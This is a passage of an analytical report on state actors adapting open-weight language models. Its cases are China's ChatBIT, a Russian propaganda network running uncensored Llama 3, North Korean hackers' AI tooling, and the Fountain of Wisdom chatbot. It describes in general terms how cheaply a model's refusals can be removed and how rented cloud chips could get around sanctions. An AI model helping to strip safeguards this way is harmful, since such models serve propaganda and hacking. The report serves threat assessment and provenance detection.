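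Accounts differ on which Llama it was. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2, as does RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, mentions Llama 2 but also points to Meta's paper on the original LLaMA. The version affects whether the weights count as pirated. Llama 2 was a free download, so using it for military work broke only the licence. The original was restricted, and a military team would probably have had to get it from the leak.

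The ChatBIT paper said that the model outperformed others that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. That figure has a weak basis. Cheung identifies the rival as Vicuna, which LMSYS had claimed reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality in an informal test judged by GPT-4. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military questions and answers would tend to pick up their wording, so it could score well without being more accurate. The paper also gives examples, including one where ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly and Vicuna did not, but a few examples picked by a model's developers prove little.

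Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT achieved much. She called its 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models train on. Meta had an interest in playing the project down. She was also comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data, and Alpaca and Vicuna were each fine-tuned on fewer examples than ChatBIT. Her point is stronger if it is about whether ChatBIT gained new analytical abilities as well as military vocabulary and style. Reuters was unable to confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

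Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized" because its terms banned military use and espionage. Days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available for American national security work (Fortune, 2024).

Other Chinese defence researchers were working with Llama. Cheung describes a paper from the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 chose the general settings for jamming enemy radar, while a separate program handled moment-to-moment tactics. In a simulation, the combination raised the program's reward scores by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Both projects suggest that military laboratories found Llama useful for research, but neither shows that it worked in the field.

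### A Russian propaganda network

Russia provides the clearest example of a state-backed group using altered Western weights in a real operation. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a network of fake news sites, very likely run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The network previously used Western AI services, but by 2025 it was probably writing its articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped pay for.

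The network does not seem to have trained these models itself. Cyber Security News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites* identifies the two candidates as popular uncensored versions, each with 8 billion weights, that anyone can download from Hugging Face. The evidence includes traces in the published articles and a script for running such models, which Dougan showed to French television. Running the models on its own servers also protected the network from account bans.

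The models let the network publish a great deal. It set up more than 300 sites in the first nine months or so of 2025, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which it had never used before. But most of the machine-written articles are reworded news stories. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished news, and just six had carried the network's own fabrications or attracted any mention on social media. The stories that spread widely were targeted fakes, such as staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers, and Recorded Future thinks that a Moscow think tank and Dougan prepared many of them. Llama 3 supplied the filler that made the sites look like real news outlets, and a small, free and fairly unreliable model is good enough for that.

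### How Pyongyang's position differs

The teams that described their training hardware all used data-centre chips, but models this small do not require them. The Tehran project's training updated 428 million weights, 408 million of them in the enlarged vocabulary layers. At 16 bytes each, the updated weights need about 7 GB of memory, and the frozen weights need roughly another 3 GB at 4 bits. A 24 GB gaming card could hold both and have memory left for the training computations, though a run like Ko-LLaMA's would probably take days on it instead of five hours.

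Open internet access may be harder to replace. Pang and colleagues gathered their articles from news sites, the Stanford group paid OpenAI for its examples, and Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations from a public website. They also started from Alpaca's training code, while the Minzu team borrowed Alpaca's prompt format and a method that others had already tried in Chinese. Someone abroad could collect such data and code for a team in Pyongyang, and a free model could now write the training examples. But a team that can't ask questions online would find it harder to get help with a training run that keeps crashing.

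Published cases are also a skewed sample. Universities seldom write up failed projects, which makes adaptation look easier than it is. Armies have reason to keep successful projects secret, so ChatBIT may not be the best model China's military has built.

Small teams with modest budgets have repeatedly altered Western models and often made them better at a particular job. None of the university or military projects came close to matching a leading developer's own post-training across the full range of tasks. Mistral may have matched it with Llama 2, but a government that wanted the same result would need chips and staff experience comparable to Mistral's.

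## North Korea's researchers, chips and foreign training

The small teams that adapted Western models needed a few people who could train neural networks, a suitable graphics card and a way to download the files. North Korea has some of each. Outsiders know most about its university researchers, who publish their work, and least about its hacking and military units, which would probably get the best chips.

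### University researchers

The most visible group is the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, the country's most prestigious university. In February 2025, the state broadcaster Voice of Korea showed the institute's members learning how ChatGPT generates text, The Korea Times (2025) reported. That June, the university's website announced that the institute aimed to use GPT technology to replace even intellectual labour, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. The staff evidently know what such models can do, but studying ChatGPT falls far short of retraining a similar model.

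North Korea's government has been building up AI research for more than a decade. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North, an American website that specialises in the country, describes a government AI institute founded in 2013 and a university centre for speech recognition and interpretation founded in 2014. Many universities have added AI programmes since 2018. In *North Korea's National Cyber–AI Strategy under Kim Jong-un*, Yoon Hoonhee (2025) found that planned science spending rose by 9.5% in 2024 and 9.0% in 2025, while the whole budget grew by less than 4% each year. The government publishes only growth rates, and the science budget now includes space research, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to AI.

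North Korea also has good programmers. In 2023, students from Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology took the top four places in a contest run by the American company HackerEarth, and the winner got a perfect score, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Many of these students come from special schools that select children through regional mathematics competitions. A programming contest does not test the skills that fine-tuning needs most, such as preparing data and working out why a training run failed, but strong programmers with published code to start from could probably learn them. A Kim Chaek graduate who defected and now programs in Seoul told NK Insider that the North has the talent but is held back by limited international exchange, internet access and powerful hardware.

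### Research Center 227

The group most relevant to hacking is much harder to assess. In March 2025, Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* (2025) reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military's foreign intelligence agency, to set up a hacking research centre called Research Center 227. Its tasks would include developing AI-based ways to steal information, and the bureau would start by recruiting about 90 computer experts. Daily NK, a Seoul news organisation with contacts inside North Korea, attributed the main claims to one unnamed source. SC Media's *North Korea launches hacking hub focused on artificial intelligence* relies on the same report.

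Two months later, DTEX (2025), a company that sells protection against threats from a client's own staff, announced a report that describes the centre as infiltrating critical infrastructure around the world. That fits poorly with the account of Daily NK's source, who said the recruits would write attack programs at home and not carry out operations abroad. According to CyberScoop, the DTEX report also says that Pyongyang wants its own AI in case sanctions cut it off from foreign technology.

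38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) adds that "reporting suggests" the centre is near the universities that train the country's programmers. Its only footnote cites an unpublished analysis by Michael Barnhart, the lead author of the DTEX report, so it may not be independent confirmation. The centre may well exist, but its size and work are uncertain. Neither Daily NK nor DTEX's announcement names a model or chip that the centre uses. If it has 90 good programmers, that is far more than a LoRA project needs.

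### What North Korean papers show

North Korea publishes very little AI research abroad. For 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Hyuk Kim searched a database of peer-reviewed papers for about 800 technical terms. The search found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. China had about 860,000. The United States had about 511,000, according to Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*, which takes the figure from Kim's data.

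The count of 161 papers could be too high or too low. The search terms included general statistical methods, so some of the papers are not really about AI. The database also leaves out North Korea's own journals, where much of the work appears. Even an exact count would be a poor guide to whether a country can fine-tune a model, because adapting someone else's model with someone else's code takes no original research.

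Yoon, who works at a South Korean institute for unification research, lists 19 papers on AI and networks from the first 2025 issues of three North Korean journals. The researchers trained or adapted neural networks to find small objects in pictures, sharpen images, predict air pollution and trace arteries in heart scans. These networks use standard international designs, and people who can train them already understand the basic procedure for fine-tuning a language model.

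Several of the 19 papers deal with language, but none of their titles mentions fine-tuning a large language model. One describes a question-answering system built on a type of network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, have largely replaced such networks since 2017. Another describes using a word-level language model to improve Korean speech recognition, and a third describes training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. Han Chol Jin, co-author of the speech paper, shares a name with the researcher who presented ChatGPT on Voice of Korea. If they are the same person, the institute's language work was still fairly small-scale in early 2025. However, the papers are only one or two pages long, which makes their quality hard to judge.

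Other North Korean writers have discussed large language models. NK Insider mentions a detailed paper on generative AI published in a Pyongyang computing journal in January 2024. Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* describes a 2025 magazine feature about GPT-4. Reading about GPT-4 takes much less skill than training a model.

The closest match to fine-tuning is a 2023 paper by Ri Jong Hyok, found by 38 North, on transfer learning. Transfer learning means reusing a model trained for one purpose for another, and fine-tuning is the most common way to do it. Ri's paper uses an "extreme learning machine", a small network in which the early connections stay at random values and only the last layer is fitted to the data. The idea is similar to fine-tuning a chatbot, but on a much smaller scale.

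Someone named Ri Jong Hyok also co-wrote a 2022 study that used reinforcement learning to train a software agent in a simulated battle. The agent earned rewards for winning, the share of its shells that hit the enemy and how long it survived. 38 North matched the two papers by the author's name, so the two Ris may be different people. Either way, North Korean researchers have used both main ideas behind post-training, though neither paper applies them to a large language model.

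The lack of a published paper on fine-tuning is weak evidence that nobody in North Korea has done it. Yoon warns that military AI research stays secret, and a hacking unit would have no reason to describe its tools in a journal. An official at South Korea's National Intelligence Service said in 2024 that there were signs that North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI, but the published remarks give no detail.

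### Training abroad

China has been the main source of foreign help. Chinese researchers co-wrote roughly 70 of the 161 papers in Kim's count. The most active partners included universities in north-eastern China, fairly close to the border. One North Korean, Ryongho Jon, earned a doctorate at China's Northeastern University and then co-wrote a 2017 paper on controlling robot motors with a neural network. Another co-author worked at an American university, the University of Detroit Mercy. In 2019, two scholars in Pyongyang and one at an American university's South Korean campus published a paper on machine recognition of printed Chinese characters.

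The United Nations banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, in Security Council Resolution 2321. Papers published after that date did not necessarily violate the ban. The 2017 motor study used some of the same Chinese grants as a 2016 paper by the same four people, so the work may have been finished before the ban. An earlier measure, Resolution 2270, prohibits transfers of goods or technology that could strengthen the North Korean military. American, European and South Korean export rules go further and can forbid technical help given in conversation. Those rules are hard to enforce at conferences or over email, and people can share a model simply by transferring files.

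Russia is becoming a second source of foreign training. Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said it was sending exchange students, interns and researchers to "countries including Russia", according to The Moscow Times. The report does not give their number or fields of study. Kim also described sanctions as a significant obstacle. Yoon notes that a 2024 treaty between Russia and North Korea names AI as a field for joint research, even though Russia voted for Resolution 2321.

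Russia's value as a place to study AI is limited. Yoon judges that it trails the leading countries in AI, and a former South Korean diplomat told NK News that it depends on imports for high-performance chips. But a North Korean student there would probably have a much better internet connection than at home, and would have colleagues to ask when a training run crashes.

North Koreans may learn more from paid AI work than from a university course, because someone employed to fine-tune models would learn practical details that published papers leave out. North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and 38 North reports that some of them look for AI jobs that offer training and access to technology. Barnhart observed one worker interview with an AI company and, on the same day, attract interest from about 20 others offering AI development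 roles. 38 North does not say how many workers have got such jobs or taken the skills back to North Korea.

### Chips

North Korea cannot make its own graphics processors (GPUs). South Korean authorities have observed only three semiconductor plants operating there, according to The Moscow Times. The 2017 UN Resolution 2397 bans exports of electronic products and parts to the country, so any new GPU has to be smuggled in.

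Some university equipment is old. Daily NK reported that laboratories at Kim Il Sung University used the GTX 980, a gaming card with 4 GB of memory that Nvidia released in 2014. In a 2020 paper on reading licence plates, researchers at the university said they had designed their software for ordinary processors because few computers had GPUs and installing them cost too much.

Somewhat newer parts appear in two reports by the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a research institute tied to South Korea's intelligence service. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) says that in the first report, published in November 2025, INSS found lightweight software for recognising faces, tracking several objects at once and synthesising speech, designed for places with little power or data.

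Press accounts of that report mention a card called the "GeForce RTX 2700". Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* uses the name, and an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC traces it to the South Korean newspaper *The Chosun Daily*. Nvidia has never sold an RTX 2700. The name is probably a typo for the RTX 2070, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory released in 2018.

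The second INSS report, from June 2026, fits that explanation. According to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), it found that most of the hardware dated from 2016 to 2018 or was second-hand and smuggled. NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* adds that the parts included older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips. Qualcomm is best known for phone processors, which can run small models on a phone or camera but are of little use for training a chatbot.

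INSS has some incentive to emphasise the North Korean threat, but reporting that the hardware is old does not obviously exaggerate it. A bigger problem is that the second report drew on university publications, which reveal only the equipment that academics mention. A military laboratory could have much better hardware.

Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (2026) quotes a source in China who said that "powerful agencies" in charge of hacking teams or military research were ordering advanced GPUs. Trading companies smuggled sanctioned goods across the border from the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Jilin. The report says the most advanced GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that some agencies were willing to pay that much. Gaming cards usually cost a few thousand dollars at most, so that price suggests data-centre chips. But the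 report relies on one unnamed source and gives no model names or quantities.

### Electricity and internet access

Yoon lists chronic power shortages among the main limits on North Korean AI, but shortages matter little for a small training run. A computer with an RTX 2070 might draw 300 watts, so two days of training would use about 14 kilowatt-hours. If the power failed, the team could resume training from the last saved copy of its adapters.

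A military site with its own generators could power even a large training run. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips. At roughly 700 watts each, they would draw about 360 kilowatts, plus more for cooling and the rest of the servers. Power shortages would be a bigger problem for a chatbot that officials across the country needed every day.

North Korea restricts internet access, but a fine-tuning team needs little of it. Yoon cites an estimate that fewer than 100,000 people can reach the worldwide web, probably foreigners and the political elite, while most others can use only a domestic network. Park Min-ju, a South Korean academic quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*, thinks it is highly likely that trainee hackers and elite IT staff use ChatGPT under supervision. One person with a connection can download a model for everyone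 else. A quantised 8-billion-weight model fits on a memory stick, and a trillion-weight one on a portable drive.

North Korea's closed network is a bigger obstacle to gathering training data and getting help with failed runs. A team in Pyongyang would have to rely on someone with internet access or on colleagues abroad for both.

### What the reported hardware could fine-tune

The table compares the reported hardware with the memory and computing needs worked out earlier. The estimates are for LoRA with the original weights stored at 4 bits.

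| Hardware | Evidence that North Korea has it | What it could fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| One GTX 980 (4 GB) | Daily NK, for university laboratories | Perhaps 3 billion weights, with short examples |
| One RTX 2070 (8 GB) | Press accounts of INSS, if "2700" is a misprint | About 7 billion weights, with short examples |
| Six or more 8 GB cards working together | No report of such a machine, but the parts are plausible | 70 billion weights, slowly |
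| One 80 GB data-centre chip | Daily NK reports orders for top-end GPUs but names no model | 70 billion weights in less than a day |
| Hundreds of data-centre chips | None | Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 |

An RTX 2070 graphics card is enough to remove a small model's refusals or teach it the style of a ministry's letters. The Russian propaganda network CopyCop probably used models with 8 billion weights, only slightly more than this card could train. A team with one such card might therefore make a Western model useful for a narrow job.

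Poor software support, as well as limited memory, would make the GTX 980 awkward to use. Nvidia dropped that generation of chips from its programming tools in 2025, so a team would have to find older versions of the training software and make them work with a newer model.

Six RTX 2070s together have 48 GB of memory, just above the 43 GB that *FinLoRA* measured for a 70-billion-weight model. If the cards took turns and each ran at the speeds Avinash measured on a newer 8 GB card, training on 10 million tokens would take 8 to 16 days. A patient team could manage that if its training settings were right. A beginner who needed 20 attempts would spend most of a year on them, while someone with a data-centre chip could finish them in two weeks.

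Reinforcement learning is harder with these parts. Chung and Du needed a 32 GB card to train a 7-billion-weight model cheaply, and none of the public reports identifies a card of that size in North Korea. The reports also don't mention the large server and 24 GB cards used to fine-tune DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model from ordinary memory. Smugglers who can deliver computers could presumably deliver this equipment too, and a state agency could easily afford it.

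Post-training a model to its developer's standard would take hundreds of data-centre chips and people who had done such work before. There is no public evidence that North Korea has the chips. Its researchers' publications show that they can train small networks for specific tasks, but nothing suggests that the country has a team with experience of training large models.

Rented machines could make up for much of the missing hardware. 38 North noted that sanctions focus on physical goods, while cloud services offer A100 and H100 chips over the internet. It urged providers to screen new customers more carefully. North Korea's IT workers are unusually well prepared to get past that screening, because they have already created fraudulent accounts on platforms that check identities. One of them could rent a data-centre chip for an afternoon, fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model and send the adapter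 home. Unless the provider noticed, outsiders studying North Korean journals and smuggling routes would see no sign of it.

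## North Korean systems seen so far

Two discoveries in 2026 revealed more about what North Koreans do with language models, but neither shows that anyone fine-tuned one. In August, Genians, a South Korean security company, described AI software on a server that North Korean hackers were using. The hackers had installed programs for running downloaded models. In November, North Korean state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which is probably a foreign model that its developers adapted in some way.

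### The Kimsuky server

Kimsuky is a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the agency that reportedly also set up Research Center 227. Genians spent months following a server that the group used to control infected computers. The operators also used the server to write software, manage stolen data and try out AI tools. Its logs recorded file names, running programs and typed text.

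The typed text suggests that the operators were North Korean. They wrote 로출 for "exposure" and 리력 for "history", where a South Korean would write 노출 and 이력, the same difference as between 로동 and 노동. They kept the northern forms even after correcting their typing. Genians also matched the operators' methods to earlier Kimsuky campaigns.

The AI software left several kinds of trace, and some prove more than others.

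| Trace on the server | What the software does | What the trace proves |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama's key files | Downloads and runs open-weight models | Someone installed it and started it at least once |
| GPT4All's folder and document database | Runs open-weight models and can search the user's documents | Someone installed it and, in Genians' view, set up document search |
| Msty's program file | Gives access to local and online models in one window | Someone installed it |
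| LLamaSharp and GPU libraries | Let a programmer build a language model into another program | Someone collected them |
| Libraries for AI agents and for OpenAI's services | Let a program use tools or call an online model | Someone collected them |
| Two archives of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser | Turn recorded speech into text | Someone collected them |
| Saved web tutorials | Explain how to use some of this software | Someone wanted to learn |

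Ollama creates its keys the first time it starts, so they show that the operators started the program and didn't just download it. But they don't show whether the operators then downloaded a model, or which one they ran. Ollama supports Western models such as Llama and Gemma, and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

The document database belongs to GPT4All's RAG feature. Genians considers it direct evidence that the operators tried to connect their own documents to a model. The company does not describe the database's contents, so it is unclear whether the operators used the feature seriously, as thousands of indexed documents would show, or only tried it briefly, as an empty database might suggest.

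The same folder held models3.json, a list of models. Genians treats the list as a clue to which models the group ran but doesn't name any of them. GPT4All uses that file name for its catalogue of downloadable models, so the list may be weak evidence of what the operators chose.

The GPU libraries make a model run faster on an Nvidia card, but anyone can download them without owning one. Like LLamaSharp, they are for inference. Genians mentions none of the standard Python libraries for fine-tuning language models.

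Whisper is the only AI model that Genians identifies by name among the files stored on this server. It is a speech recogniser from the American company OpenAI, whose weights anyone can download. The hackers could use it to make recorded calls and meetings searchable.

The tutorials were mostly Korean-language blog and forum pages that the operators had saved whole. One explained, with examples, how to run a language model in the programming language C#. Another was a beginner's guide to machine learning with ML.NET, Microsoft's toolkit for C# programmers. A third covered image classification with ML.NET, which usually involves retraining the last part of an existing network. This tutorial is the closest in the collection to fine-tuning, but it concerns small image models, not chatbots.

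### How much the missing training files prove

Genians found no large training datasets or fine-tuned model files on the server. It concluded that the group was at a stage of "research and knowledge acquisition", learning to build existing models into its own tools.

That is fairly good evidence against a large training project on this server, but weaker evidence against a small one. Removing a model's refusals can take only a few dozen examples, which would fit in a short text file, and the resulting adapter file might be no bigger than a few photographs. A team that trained on another machine, whether its own or rented, might leave nothing on this server.

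The tutorials are evidence against secret fine-tuning by the same people, because anyone who had already retrained a language model would probably not need an introductory guide to running one. A different team in the same group could still have fine-tuned a model.

The operators also used ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. They typed technical questions in Korean, put them through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. A local model would have kept those questions private, so they presumably found ChatGPT's answers better or the service more convenient. If they had a retrained model, it had not replaced ChatGPT.

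All this evidence comes from one company's report on one group's server. Genians sells software that detects such attacks and recommends it at the end of the report, so it has some interest in making the hackers look advanced. Its finding that they were not training models is easier to believe because it goes against that interest.

The situation may also have changed since then. In November 2026, Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported on an analysis that found North Korean hacking groups routinely using AI, from researching targets to writing malware. The groups could do this with existing models, without training any themselves.

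### Fountain of Wisdom

The chatbot's full name is "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom". Its developers displayed it at a national IT exhibition in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October 2026, and the educational channel Ryongnamsan TV broadcast a demonstration on 17 November. These details come from a 38 North analysis that Reuters summarised in *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), carried by Dunya News.

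Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built the chatbot with Phurunhanul Trading Company, a Pyongyang software developer. State media showed the institute studying ChatGPT in February 2025, twenty months before it had the chatbot ready to exhibit. The institute's reading included a document called "GPT-4 Example: Essay Writing", according to Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea*.

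Fountain of Wisdom answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English and also translates. Its interface looks much like ChatGPT's, as Harrison Dupré (2026) noted in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*. An on-screen notice reads, in 38 North's translation, "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions." It adds that users alone are responsible if they use the system for malicious purposes.

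In addition to the notice, the developers used a separate program, called a classifier, that appears to check each question first and pass only those it labels as questions of factual knowledge to the language model.

The broadcast did not reveal the hardware, and Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) notes that the training data and the accuracy of the answers are also unknown. A televised demonstration shows only the questions the developers chose. Fountain of Wisdom was not on the exhibition's list of the ten best IT products, which may mean it did not work very well.

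### Why INSS thinks the model is foreign

INSS, the South Korean institute tied to the intelligence service, judged in Issue Brief 919 (26 November 2026) that Fountain of Wisdom is very probably a modified version of a model published by a foreign company. Park Gwang-ha (2026) set out the institute's reasoning in *INSS: North Korea's AI "Fountain of Wisdom" is probably a modified foreign model*, a Korean-language article for the technology site ZDNet Korea.

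INSS credits North Korean researchers with training only one successful language model themselves, a small one that helps software read handwriting. According to Radio Free Asia, researchers at the State Academy of Sciences described that model in a paper in June. They built a scaled-down version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it on Korean text.

Copying GPT-2's design does not require its weights. Kim Min-jung, who directs INSS's centre for advanced technology strategy, told Radio Free Asia that the paper does not establish that North Korea downloaded the weights or that the chatbot uses foreign technology. The paper does show somewhat more skill than the journal papers from early 2025, because GPT-2 is a transformer. A chatbot that answers science questions in two languages is still far more advanced than a handwriting aid.

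INSS also looked at the hardware listed in North Korean papers. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University used four Titan XP cards, which Nvidia released in 2017, for a 2022 paper. Researchers at the State Academy of Sciences used one Tesla P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, for a 2025 paper. Others listed an RTX 2070, so the "RTX 2700" in earlier press reports was almost certainly a misprint. INSS estimates that training a chatbot from scratch on four cards this old would take decades.

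The formula for training supports that estimate if the chatbot is about as large as a typical small open-weight model. Pretraining 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes

6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10^22 operations.

Four Titan XP cards would need 38 years, even on the generous assumption that each sustained 10^13 operations a second. At that rate, they could train a much smaller model, with 1 billion weights, on 20 billion tokens in about five weeks, since that takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

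The hardware in these papers is therefore too weak to train an equivalent of Gemma or Qwen from scratch, but it could be enough for a smaller chatbot. That chatbot would probably be poor at science and translation, though it might manage a few rehearsed answers on television. Its developers would also need twenty billion tokens of text, about 2,000 times the size of Jeon and Akdemir's collection of newspaper articles. North Korean academics may also have access to better hardware than their papers mention.

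INSS's last reason is the combination of the notice and the question filter. A foreign model has learned from South Korean websites, among other sources, and INSS argues that further training on North Korean material does not erase that knowledge. Experiments on other models support this. Qwen3-8B still recognised the right answers to geography questions after researchers trained it to refuse those questions. Developers who cannot remove forbidden knowledge have good reason to filter questions about it.

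However, INSS acknowledges that a model trained in North Korea could have the same filter, which weakens its argument considerably. Any chatbot can produce a false or insulting sentence about the leader, and no North Korean developer would want to be held responsible for one. If, for example, developers would install such a filter 95% of the time on a foreign model and 75% of the time on their own, seeing the filter would raise the odds that the model is foreign by only about a quarter. The evidence about skill and hardware matters much more.

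38 North had reached a similar conclusion about a week earlier. It thought the model was more likely to be an open-weight one from an American or Chinese laboratory than one developed entirely in North Korea. The two assessments are not fully independent, because both draw on the same broadcast and INSS had seen 38 North's analysis.

The INSS brief also makes a policy argument that depends on the foreign-model reading. It says that sanctions built around blocking chips should be rethought, because published models are not subject to export controls and give North Korea a chatbot without advanced chips. Having a policy argument doesn't make the brief's technical reasoning wrong, and the calculation above gives much the same answer for any model of useful size.

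### Western or Chinese?

None of these assessments identifies the model. In Park Gwang-ha's account, INSS attributes it to a foreign company without specifying a country. 38 North gives an American example, Google's Gemma, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen. Kim Min-jung mentions both and Meta's Llama, but as examples of models that anyone can download.

If Fountain of Wisdom is built on Qwen, it does not use Western weights. If it is built on Gemma or Llama, its developers may have breached a licence or sanctions, but they would not have stolen the weights.

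### Other explanations for the chatbot

North Korea presents the chatbot as its own work. *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026) quotes the country's description of it as a "development of our style generative AI model". "Our style" is a stock political phrase in North Korea, also used for the government's version of socialism. It could describe a model trained in Pyongyang or a foreign one adapted for North Korea. The ruling party named AI as an emerging industry at its latest congress, and INSS thinks the government wanted an achievement to show in the first year of its new five-year plan. That would give the government a reason not to disclose a foreign base model.

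The developers may also have put an unmodified foreign model behind a new interface. Current open-weight models can answer science questions in Korean and English and translate between the two. Park and colleagues found that North Korean wording is only a minor obstacle. The filter is a separate program, so adding it would not have required changing the weights.

Even the northern style would not prove fine-tuning. Most chatbot software adds hidden instructions to each conversation, which could include the model's name and a requirement to use northern spelling. A short program could replace any southern spellings that slipped through. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) could supply passages from North Korean textbooks.

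"Adapted" could therefore mean anything from a new name and a filter to weeks of training on North Korean text. Kim Min-jung assumes that developers who download a model then train it with their own language and data, and 38 North raised the same possibility. This is a reasonable guess about what a university AI institute would do, but it isn't based on anything shown in the broadcast that would require a fine-tuned model.

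The institute could probably have fine-tuned a small model, since four Titan XPs have 48 GB of memory in total. Achieving a consistent North Korean style would have been a good reason to do so. An adapted foreign model is by far the most likely explanation for Fountain of Wisdom, but it is largely unclear whether the adaptation included fine-tuning.

### How to find out where a model came from

Outsiders could settle much of this with better access to the chatbot. The table shows what they should expect to find under each explanation.

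| Test | Trained in North Korea | Unmodified foreign model | Fine-tuned foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it splits words into tokens | Differently from known models, unless the developers borrowed a vocabulary | Same as the original | Same as the original, perhaps with extra tokens |
| Its wrong answers to obscure questions | Little more overlap than between any two models | Nearly all the same as the original's | Many the same |
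| Its spelling, without hidden instructions | Northern | Mostly southern | Northern, if the training covered it |
| Its weights | Unlike any published model's | Identical, apart from any rounding | Very similar, with small differences |

The way a chatbot splits Korean words into tokens could point to the family of models it was built on. Developers choose a model's vocabulary of tokens before pretraining, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen each have a different one. Someone who fine-tunes a model normally keeps the vocabulary or, like the Ko-LLaMA team, adds to it. Many chatbots display an answer while they are still generating it, so a slowed-down video can show where one token ends and the next begins. Television footage might be good enough, unless the interface shows text in larger blocks.

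Vocabularies also contain a few tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. When a user asks the model to repeat one, it may write something else entirely. Each model family has its own set, so these tokens are a useful second check on which family a model comes from.

A matching vocabulary does not prove that the weights match, because a North Korean team training its own small model might reuse Qwen's vocabulary file to save work.

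Shared wrong answers are better evidence, because a question usually has only one right answer but many wrong ones. Suppose a tester asks about obscure chemical compounds and finds 100 questions that both Fountain of Wisdom and Gemma get wrong. If each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, two unrelated models would give the same wrong answer to about ten of them by chance. Agreement on 40 would be very hard to explain by chance.

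Unrelated models make the same errors more often than chance predicts, because they learn from many of the same websites. The tester would therefore need to compare Fountain of Wisdom with several models and see whether one matched it unusually closely. Fine-tuning on official documents would probably leave many of these errors in place, since it mostly changes style and adds new material. The tester could use science questions, so the filter would be less of a problem.

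Asking the chatbot who made it is one of the least reliable ways to find out. The developers can easily choose its answer, and models sometimes name the wrong company because their training text contains so many conversations with other chatbots.

It would be much harder to tell from answers alone whether the developers had fine-tuned the model. Hidden instructions, passages from a document archive and quantisation also change an answer's wording, so a tester who saw northern spelling would not know whether fine-tuning or one of these had caused it.

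The model files would resolve this. A tester could subtract each grid of weights in a published model from the matching grid in the North Korean copy:

*difference* = *North Korean weights* − *published weights*.

If the developers changed nothing, the difference is zero everywhere. If they merged in a LoRA adapter like the one in the earlier 4,096 by 4,096 example, every row of the difference is a combination of the same eight rows, a pattern that would almost never arise by accident. Full fine-tuning leaves small differences without this pattern.

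If the developers trained the model from random weights, its weights would not resemble those of the published model. The correlation between two unrelated grids of weights of that size is typically about 0.0002, while the correlation between a fine-tuned copy and its original is usually close to 1.

Quantisation makes the comparison harder, because rounding can hide small changes. The tester would have to round the published model the same way before subtracting. A developer could also disguise a copy by rewriting its weights without changing its answers, as Rosati and colleagues did for a different purpose. The makers of a chatbot for exhibitions and universities would probably not bother.

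Whether outsiders get the chatbot's files depends on how North Korea distributes it. INSS expects it to go to educational institutions, probably for science and engineering. If those institutions receive copies to run on their own computers, a copy could eventually leave the country, as North Korean tablets and software have. If users connect to a central server over the domestic network, outsiders are more likely to get screenshots and second-hand answers than the files.

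### No sign of stolen weights

Nothing in either case points to a stolen model. The programs on the Kimsuky server are made to run published models, and the one model Genians names is a free download. A free model could do everything Fountain of Wisdom is known to do. A leading closed model would probably be far too large for the graphics cards reported in North Korean papers.

Theft would be difficult to recognise from a chatbot's answers. If Fountain of Wisdom repeated the peculiar mistakes of a closed model such as Claude, it might contain stolen weights, but it might equally be an open-weight model that its developers had improved by distillation from Claude. The closed model's developer could tell the difference by comparing Fountain of Wisdom's files with its own, but only if it could obtain them.

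## Could North Korea steal closed weights, and would it need to?

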